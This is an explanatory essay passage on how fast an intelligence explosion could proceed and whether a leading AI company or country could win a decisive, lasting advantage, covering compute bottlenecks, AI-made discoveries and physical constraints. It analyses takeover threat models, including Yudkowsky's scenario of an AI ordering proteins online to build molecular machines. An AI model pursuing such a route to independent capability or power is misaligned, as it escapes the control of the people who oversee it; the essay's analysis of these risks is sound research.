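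Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which automation arrives gradually over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30 percent, but this version also used a higher r and a greater distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the specific numbers. The simulation is most useful for ruling out extremes. If its ranges are about right, a tenfold acceleration averaged over a year is possible, but a thirtyfold one would need a radically new way of building AI.

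### Computing power for experiments

Automated AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If they cannot make do with fewer or smaller experiments, most of them would soon be waiting for chips at a company that had millions. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, a company can make up for scarce computing power with more labour. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits how much research the company can do, however much it has of the other.

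Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity by comparing the price of computing power relative to wages with the amount used per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two models they used gave opposite answers.

The baseline model counts raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, so they must have bought much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

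Their frontier-experiments model counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. These runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if experiments were indispensable. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

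The choice between the models therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If the elasticity is above 1, full automation can set off an explosion if the return to research is high enough. If it is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could already have caused one, which they consider fairly implausible.

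Better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck in the frontier-experiments model. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more powerful model with the same chips, so experiments have to be more ambitious to stay close to the frontier. A company would avoid the bottleneck if its AI researchers became steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

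Some evidence suggests that automated researchers could learn more from limited computing power. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson add that plentiful AI labour could find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop experiments as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that don't need large runs, such as fine-tuning. However, a small experiment may miss an idea that works only at large scale, as the transformer's modest gains in small runs suggest.

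Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle the question. They had only 27 observations, and no direct figures for research computing at most companies. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, their estimates would still hold. If it changed over time, the frontier-experiments result could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs used 10 percent.

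Even if compute limits how much AI researchers can speed up software progress, that limit might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. That would prevent an endless explosion but leave plenty of room for a fast takeoff.

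In the discussion of the essay, a reader objected that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has already changed by several orders of magnitude. If the two were as hard to substitute for each other as the essay assumed, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and neither has. This is the argument that most favours an explosion. Davidson found it persuasive for raw computing power but less so for near-frontier experiments, which are the bottleneck that most threatens an explosion.

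### Data and tasks that resist automation

The supply of internet data for training AI is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite, and people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies partly avoid these problems by letting a model attempt many tasks and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. AI research has some of the same advantage, because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure whether it runs faster.

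Biology and many other subjects offer slower and less reliable feedback than AI research, so a company could accelerate its research without its AI improving equally at everything. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of the feedback loop usually measure efficiency and therefore describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. These models could understate the effect, since a company would also try to make its AI more intelligent. But even unlimited labour from today's AI might not produce good judgement in areas where nobody can score the answers.

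In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities alone can keep the feedback loop going. The result might be rapid discoveries in mathematics and software alongside slow progress in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress in every field. The acceleration could spread if the narrow system discovered, for instance, how to learn from far fewer examples.

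Some parts of AI research may also be hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could turn an explosion into a temporary *growth spurt*. Suppose training an AI involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and automated researchers can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, improving that step can at most double the efficiency of the whole process, so the spurt ends once they have made most of that gain. Improvements can also run out because a process is already efficient. For example, code that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

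Tasks that AI cannot do now may be automated later. If AI learns to do them before the gains from automating other tasks run out, one burst of progress can lead into the next. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model, by Davidson and three economists, in which automation that advances quickly enough in both software and hardware leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will matter. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, so at least one kind of everyday research work is not yet fully automated.

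### Training runs and the length of each cycle

The equation behind r assumes that every software improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a model before it can contribute. The longest training runs take three months or more, so even if AI researchers had all their ideas in an afternoon, they might have to wait months for a more intelligent model to help them.

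Companies have two ways around this. They can keep improving an existing model through fine-tuning and better tools, which takes much less time, or they can use some of their efficiency gains to train the next model faster instead of making it more capable. Davidson and Houlden modelled the second option by shortening each training run in step with the pace of software progress. This made almost no difference to their results, because each time the pace doubled, the company needed only one extra doubling of software efficiency to halve its training time.

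Ord argues that the time for one full cycle, which he calls the *generation time*, deserves more attention. Growth can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations fit in before then. They can fit if each takes half as long as the last, but not if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, even though these also become shorter without limit. If the generation time has a minimum, growth cannot become infinite by any date, no matter how much better each generation is than the last.

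Ord's argument matters even though no serious participant in the debate expects infinite growth, because it also changes the likely shape of a real explosion. Suppose that each generation has twice the ability of the one before. If a generation takes six months, ability grows fourfold in a year. If automation cuts that time to one month, ability grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The growth rate rises while the generations are getting shorter and levels off once they cannot get any shorter. Ability then grows at a fast, steady rate until it approaches some other limit.

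Ord finds this sequence quite plausible. It allows for a very fast takeoff or one that ends almost as soon as it begins, depending on how short a generation can become and how much improvement remains by then. He expects some parts of the process to speed up far more than others. A new way of manufacturing chips may take decades, whereas an AI can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, though this alone improves only a small part of what makes it good at research.

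Nobody can tell from growth figures alone how such a process will end. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth might keep accelerating for years, or it might be about to settle at a steady rate because generations cannot get any shorter.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating without further growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of more efficient algorithms on an AI's abilities, and the effect of those abilities on research productivity. Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1.

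The calculation uses a value of 1 for the return to research, since algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while the main research inputs also roughly tripled. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to that score. With these values, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

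Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the effect at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was uncertain. Even if AI later made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated, that is a gain of only about 9 percent per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

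This is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, because AI can make a company faster without starting an acceleration that would continue if the company stopped adding staff and chips. The 9 percent is also an average over a period when AI went from helping little to doing much of the coding, so the latest models may add considerably more per point.

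The threshold is as uncertain as the figure Cunningham and colleagues compare it with. They list another estimate, by Ho, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, below their estimate of the actual effect. But the inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps organise the evidence, but at present it can put the loop above or below the threshold.

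### Measurements that would settle the question

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Since 2024 they have disclosed little about how much computing power they use to train each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Measuring algorithmic improvements at several model sizes would show whether they depend on scale. The historical estimates of r are a fair guide to a company with fixed chips if the improvements work equally well at every size, but are too high if most of the gains appear only in ever larger models.

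Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. A company that spends efficiently will spend more on whatever adds most to its research. If AI researchers account for 10 percent of the budget, for example, running 1 percent more of them should raise total research effort by about 0.1 percent. No public data exist on this share, although it is one of the clearest signs of how much the feedback loop matters to the companies themselves.

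The best test of the computing bottleneck would be an experiment in which a company randomly gave some teams more labour and others more computing power, then compared their progress. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make this cheaper. A rougher alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone brought most of the gain, that would favour Whitfill and Wu's baseline model. If it brought little unless computing power doubled as well, that would favour their frontier-experiments model, and millions of automated researchers would speed up progress much less than one would expect from their number.

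Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. The most direct evidence on r would come from a project that kept its chips fixed while successive AI models took over more of its research. Once people had stopped contributing, an r above 1 would mean that each doubling of efficiency took less time than the one before. A few such doublings would be better evidence about the next few years than any estimate from when humans did the research, but by then the company might already be well ahead of everyone else.

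## How quickly would better AI become new technologies?

A company whose AI research keeps accelerating ends up with better AI, but to gain power over others it still has to turn that AI into weapons, machines, medicines or chips that its rivals lack. How long this takes depends mainly on how much of the work a computer can do and how much has to happen in laboratories and factories.

### A century of progress in a decade

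*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years is more likely than not. If progress in the century after 1925 had been ten times as fast, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

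Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of AI workers can grow about 25-fold a year. This growth makes little difference to technology while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job. Once AI contributes as much as the world's ten million or so human researchers, total research effort starts to grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

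Progress does not increase in proportion to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers getting in each other's way, the effects that β and λ represent in models of AI software. They calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, almost doubling every year.

A rough check gives a similar answer. If research effort grows 4 percent a year for a century, the century's total is about 1,250 times the first year's research. Fitting that total into ten years of steady growth requires effort to rise about 850-fold. This assumes that researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. If doubling their number makes progress only 41 percent faster (a λ of 0.5), effort has to rise about 25,000-fold.

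Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario exceeds these figures. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing, that AI does not speed up its own improvement, and that growth in chips and efficiency is slower than today. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Their argument therefore does not need a software intelligence explosion, and someone who thinks the return to software research is below 1 could still accept it.

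The argument is weakest on physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to allow for slow tests and scarce equipment, but they assume this margin rather than measure it. If some experiments cannot be skipped, extra thinking stops helping once researchers have planned every available experiment as well as they can, however much research effort has grown.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average. The world could make a century of progress in a decade even if medicine did not advance, as long as mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. For example, if half of all fields sped up twentyfold and the other half not at all, the average would be 10.5 times the old pace. Averaging makes the century-in-a-decade figure easier to defend but less useful for predicting a singleton. An organisation gains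 power from particular technologies, and a century of progress in pure mathematics might help it less than an effective missile defence system would.

### Three feedback loops

Computer chips matter more than most inventions because better or more plentiful chips also improve the AI. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson and colleagues separate this effect from the improvement of software and describe three loops:

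| Loop | What AI does | Length of a cycle | Who is likely to gain | Chance that this loop alone keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About three months for a new model, less for fine-tuning | The United States, possibly one company | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Does the research of chip designers and toolmakers | Many months | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | About 65% |
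| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states | About 80% |

The software loop favours whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms. Most of both are in the United States, and one company could pull far ahead without outside help.

In the chip technology loop, AI would take over research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines). A factory can start printing a new design within weeks. However, Nvidia's sales of AI chips have recently doubled about once a year, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many new chips as already exist would take roughly twelve months. An AI company would depend on all these firms, and any one of them could delay production.

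The chip production loop is the slowest because it includes mining, construction and power supply as well as the factories. Davidson and colleagues expect it to favour countries that have strong industry and can approve construction quickly, which authoritarian governments may find easier.

The faster the loop, the lower its figure in the last column of the table. Software improvements may run into diminishing returns, but robots that can build robots should at least double their output whenever their number doubles. In past chip research, each doubling of research inputs produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The software loop, which is the most likely to favour a single company, is therefore the least certain to keep accelerating. The percentages are rough guesses, and they leave out regulation and war.

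Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first. AI companies can record their own work and use it as training data, whereas much of the skill in chip-making is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices. In one scenario they find plausible, software efficiency rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then progress stalls. The leading AI company would have a large advantage in AI but would have to wait for new chips, which would give its suppliers time to bargain. In another, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to make chips before progress stalls.

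### What AI discovers now

AI already produces new results in several fields, most impressively where the work needs no laboratory. In October 2026 OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, still less than a month's salary for many mathematicians.

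Harder problems can cost much more. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars running roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. The company began on 1 September and announced a solution about a week later. A company with enough chips can therefore move a very large workforce of AI agents to a new research problem almost overnight, which no university or government laboratory could do with human researchers.

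The proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, also came quickly. According to *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs*, a Chinese news report (Yang, 2026), OpenAI's model produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October, and the next day the company had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

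On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found for the invariant subspace problem. The problem is, roughly, whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed one that does not. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer proof separately and ran it through three checking programs, all of which accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). It also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem.

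These are major discoveries, but none of them is a technology. Leech and colleagues judge that one of the most important results in the October release, on the Riemann zeta function, has no practical use. Even results about computing can be far from an application. OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems. Much faster programs might therefore exist for many tasks, but Yang notes that finding them and putting them to use will still take researchers a lot of work.

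The October release also includes a faster way to multiply matrices, according to *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow 2026). It multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with *n*^3 for the method taught in schools. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on such multiplications, so a method that was faster in practice could make AI cheaper. But earlier methods of this type saved time only on matrices much larger than anyone uses, and the new one may have the same problem.

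A theorem can give an organisation power sooner in cryptography, because the organisation can use a code-breaking algorithm as soon as it has a computer that can run it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* already included a result on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack on certain structured lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the two American standards the panel examined, but expects the attack to improve.

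The new attack also requires a large quantum computer, one of the most difficult machines anyone has tried to build. A company could therefore discover the attack entirely in software and still be unable to use it. An attack that ran on ordinary computers would be much more valuable to a single organisation. The New York Times has reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.

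Biology needs more physical work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Protein-Design Preprint* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory tests it describes, 35 of 322 designs (10.9 percent) bound their targets, with at least one for each target. The older specialised system RFdiffusion had a success rate of 19 percent in its original paper.

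Changing an existing protein was easier than designing one from scratch. When the models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, 128 of 182 new versions (70 percent) still bound. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models designed proteins that worked for 14 of 15 targets. That figure counts targets for which at least one design worked, so it is not comparable with GPT-6.2's 10.9 percent, which is a share of individual designs.

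A success rate of 11 percent is useful because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of binding, testing 20 gives about a 90 percent chance that at least one will bind. But binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also be safe, reach the right part of the body and have the intended effect there.

These results bear on Yudkowsky's example of an AI that orders proteins over the internet and uses them to build molecular machines. General AI models can now design proteins that work, and OpenAI used an outside company, Onava, to test them. But a molecular factory would need many parts to work together. If it had ten parts and each had an 11 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten worked on the first attempt would be less than one in a billion. The AI could test the parts separately and correct its mistakes,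 but that would take many rounds of laboratory work, a delay that Yudkowsky's story mostly avoids.

### Experiments, factories and regulators

The slow experiments, new supply chains and regulations that Chan and colleagues point to can take far longer than designing a technology. Moderna, for example, settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020. Trials and review took another eleven months, even though governments paid for factories in advance and let the stages overlap. In the middle of 2021, most people in the world had still not received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

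Design is also a small part of many weapons programmes. Building factories and producing enriched uranium and plutonium took around 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with four for design, three for tests and three for building a factory. If AI makes the design work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over six years. To finish within one year, the organisation would also have to cut the tests and construction from six years to less than one.

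Simulation could shorten the tests, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to help in biochemistry, materials science and robotics. They also think AI researchers could learn more from existing data. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the knowledge used to build it. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that computer-only tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice. OpenAI's newest internal model outscored RFdiffusion by 43.7 to 27.8 percent on one such test, but laboratory experiments are still needed to show whether its designs are better.

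An organisation can also run experiments in parallel. If engineers would normally try one engine design a year for three years, they could build all three at once and save two years. With almost unlimited AI labour, they could spend the equivalent of thousands of years deciding which designs to build. But parallel experiments do not help when a single test is slow. For example, giving a drug to five times as many patients for one year does not show whether it prevents a disease for five years.

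Robots might eventually remove the need for human manual labour. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that without robots, an intelligence explosion would gradually end once extra thinking stopped being useful, perhaps because everyone already had the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision. It estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if they were converted. American car makers made a similar switch to military aircraft in the Second World War.

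That precedent also shows how long the switch might take. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and did not reach its target of one aircraft an hour until 1944, even with the full support of a government at war. Engineers would also have to develop robots good enough to be worth making. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general dexterity of early 2025 robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Better AI should help, since teaching a robot to control its movements is largely a software problem.

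Until then, AI could direct engineers and technicians, who already know how to assemble equipment and run laboratories. It could plan their work, check the results and explain unfamiliar procedures. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people under AI management to build the first capable robots, which could then build factories and more robots. They call the resulting growth an *industrial explosion* and think industrial output might eventually double every few years, or even every few months. They expect the explosion to start fairly gradually because people have to do the early work.

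According to 80,000 Hours, an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms could take 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating expansion of industry. If the change depends mainly on chips and robots, it could take 5 to 20 years. The slower path gives several countries time to build the same factories, whereas the faster one could leave one company with far better AI before the physical expansion has really begun.

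Slow physical work holds back some technologies more than others. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient. An organisation that wanted only to threaten others might therefore need far less industry than one that wanted to protect its own population from retaliation.

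### What an organisation could develop by itself

The table sorts technologies by how much work would remain after AI had done everything possible in a data centre.

| Technology | Work that AI could do in a data centre | Work that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | Almost everything | Supplying chips and electricity |
| Tools for attacking or defending computers | Finding flaws, writing and testing code | Reaching systems that are not online |
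| Code-breaking | Finding the algorithm | Little on ordinary computers; otherwise building a quantum computer |
| New proteins and drugs | Designing candidates | Laboratory tests, clinical trials and production |
| Drone swarms | Designing the drones and their control software | Buying parts, assembly and field tests |
| Advanced chips | Much of the design | Specialised machines, materials and factories in several countries |
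| Missile defence or a large nuclear arsenal | Simulation and much of the engineering | Test sites, heavy industry and, for warheads, nuclear material |

A leading AI company could develop the first three with little outside help, apart from attacks that need a quantum computer. It could keep the work secret, since it already has the staff and data centres. It could hire an outside laboratory to work on new proteins, as OpenAI did. Medicines would still need clinical trials and regulatory approval.

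It is harder to judge how quickly an organisation could build drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and they infer that an organisation might build them quickly and in secret. But the space the drones take up is a poor guide to how hard they would be to manufacture. A factory that made a million a day would need more than twenty years to make eight billion, and the world's phone makers together ship only a little over a billion phones a year. A smaller swarm could still be dangerous, and an organisation could assemble one from parts already on sale.

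Advanced chips and large weapons systems would require far more partners. A company that tried to build them alone would have to hire thousands of people, order unusual equipment and occupy sites that satellites can see. States already have armed forces, weapons factories and the authority to waive their own regulations, so a company allied with a state could turn better AI into military power much sooner than a company working alone. The United States and China could turn better AI into military power on a large scale, though they would need foreign suppliers for some of the most advanced chips and machines.

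## Would the leader's advantage grow or shrink?

A new weapon or a faster chip gives its inventor little power if competitors have the same thing a month later. Researchers have used simple growth models to study whether a lead would last. Rankings of released AI models now also give some evidence of how quickly followers catch up.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Christiano expects the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, accepted that forecast for the sake of argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He still saw a chance of at least 30 percent that one project would become able to take over the world.

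Kokotajlo's argument began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and fighter planes improved just as dramatically in the next century. Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier, so a 30-year lead would have been enough for world domination. If everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be worth as much, and leads of that length are fairly common. The Soviet Union took more than three years to match the American atomic bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

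Kokotajlo also gave reasons why an AI company might keep such a lead. Leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become 10 to 100 times faster at stealing secrets. Investors already support AI companies that go years without a profit, so the leader would not have to sell everything it invents. He imagined the leading companies "going quiet", using everyone else's published research while hiding their own. He thought a single project would leak much less than a whole economy such as Britain's, which had tried and failed to keep its industrial inventions at home.

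In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written over a year later, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with AI projects if each keeps all its discoveries secret. In reality, a project learns most of what it knows from others. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

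Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is one year. If progress then becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year. Even if the leader now has 150 ideas that the follower lacks, its lead has fallen to about eight weeks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

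He made an exception for a takeoff in which research is concentrated in one place. If a single company did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. He gave no calculation, but the same imaginary ideas show why the share matters. At 100 ideas a year, a 30-year lead is 3,000 ideas. If the world's research speeds up a hundredfold, to 10,000 ideas a year, and everyone except the leader publishes everything, a leader who makes 30 percent of the discoveries has 3,000 secret ideas after one year. A leader who makes 10 percent needs three years to reach the same number. If research speeds up only tenfold, the two leaders need 10 and 30 years respectively.

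This leaves out leaks and the chance that rivals will make the same discoveries, and both do more damage the longer the leader has to wait. A decisive lead is therefore most plausible if progress is extremely fast and one actor does a large part of it. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo was thinking more of a company gaining control of the US government than of one going to war with it.

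### How a fixed delay can produce a growing gap

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output, without attacking anybody. Countries now grow at roughly steady percentage rates, so an economy eight times the size of another stays about eight times its size if both grow equally fast. Advanced AI and robots could change this because a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation:

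**Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

Here *Y₀* is an economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. The economy's growth rate is *k* times its current size, so the rate doubles when the economy doubles in size. The table uses a *k* of 0.02 and two countries with starting sizes of 1 and 0.8, which initially grow at 2 and 1.6 percent a year.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower | Leader's share of the total |
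|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 25 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 40 | 5 | 2.22 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 45 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 49 | 50 | 3.70 | 13.5 | 93% |

As in the earlier example of two AI projects six months apart, the delay between leader and follower stays the same while the ratio between them grows. The follower reaches a size of 1 in year 12.5 and a size of 2 in year 37.5, always 12.5 years after the leader. The equation gives infinite output in year 50, so it must stop holding before then. Davidson thinks economies would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything, and he considers it plausible that the most advanced ones could double in weeks.

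Kokotajlo's two cars behave in the same way as long as there is no wind. Davidson's equation also leaves out outside influences, because it assumes that each country grows entirely by its own efforts. He therefore considers what happens when countries trade with one another and copy one another's inventions.

### Trade, copying and the 50 percent threshold

If countries trade freely, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. So a country has to produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

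Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but if American output went from a third of the rest of the world's to eight thirds, its share would be 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

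Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chip-printing machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, leaving the leader with more than half of the total. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. The leader's position is less secure if the damage is uneven, because a country that lost access to the only maker of an essential machine might see its output fall much further than the country that had the machine.

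Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies that already existed. A leader in AI would have to invent everything, while its followers could buy one of its robots and take it apart to copy it.

He also expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and skilled manual workers are outside the United States, and American AI would be worth far more if it could direct them. An American AI system might show German workers how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots and the next generation they built would then be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for this business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made the United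 States richer, and American companies might lose the business to Chinese ones.

Davidson's last objection concerns coalitions. If 100 people each controlled 1 percent of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a coalition could overcome this fear if its members shared an ideology. A single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop one part of the economy from breaking away.

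He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extended today's export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in one country might also attempt it.

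The lead might still be temporary, because followers could catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. Davidson suggests that a country could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country with 90 percent of the world's output could make its position permanent by taking even 90 percent of the rest.

### One company against the rest of the world

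Davidson thinks it unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world, though more plausible than one might expect. The company would automate AI research before its competitors and make a burst of rapid progress. It would use its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, since it could attract more investment and get more out of each chip than anyone else. It might also lobby for rules that favoured it, or sabotage its rivals. While this monopoly lasted, the company would control almost all of the world's intellectual work, if one counts AI labour by quality as well as quantity.

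The leading company would still lack factories, machines and vehicles. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much for any company to buy. The company would therefore need machines that could build more machines. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of them and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the machines double in number every month, it finishes with $512 trillion and owns more than everyone else combined. If they double once a year, as Davidson expected soon after AI could do all human work, it finishes with only about $1.7 trillion.

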